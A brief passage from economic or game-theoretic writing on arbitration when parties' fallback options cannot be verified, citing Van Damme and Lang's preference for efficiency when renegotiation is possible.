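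An arbitrator who cannot verify the parties' fallbacks must choose between efficiency and responding to those fallbacks. Van Damme and Lang lean towards efficiency when the parties can renegotiate, because two people who both know that disagreement is wasteful are unlikely to abide by it. The arbitrator does not have to choose if a seller can prove her fallback, for example with a written offer from another buyer.
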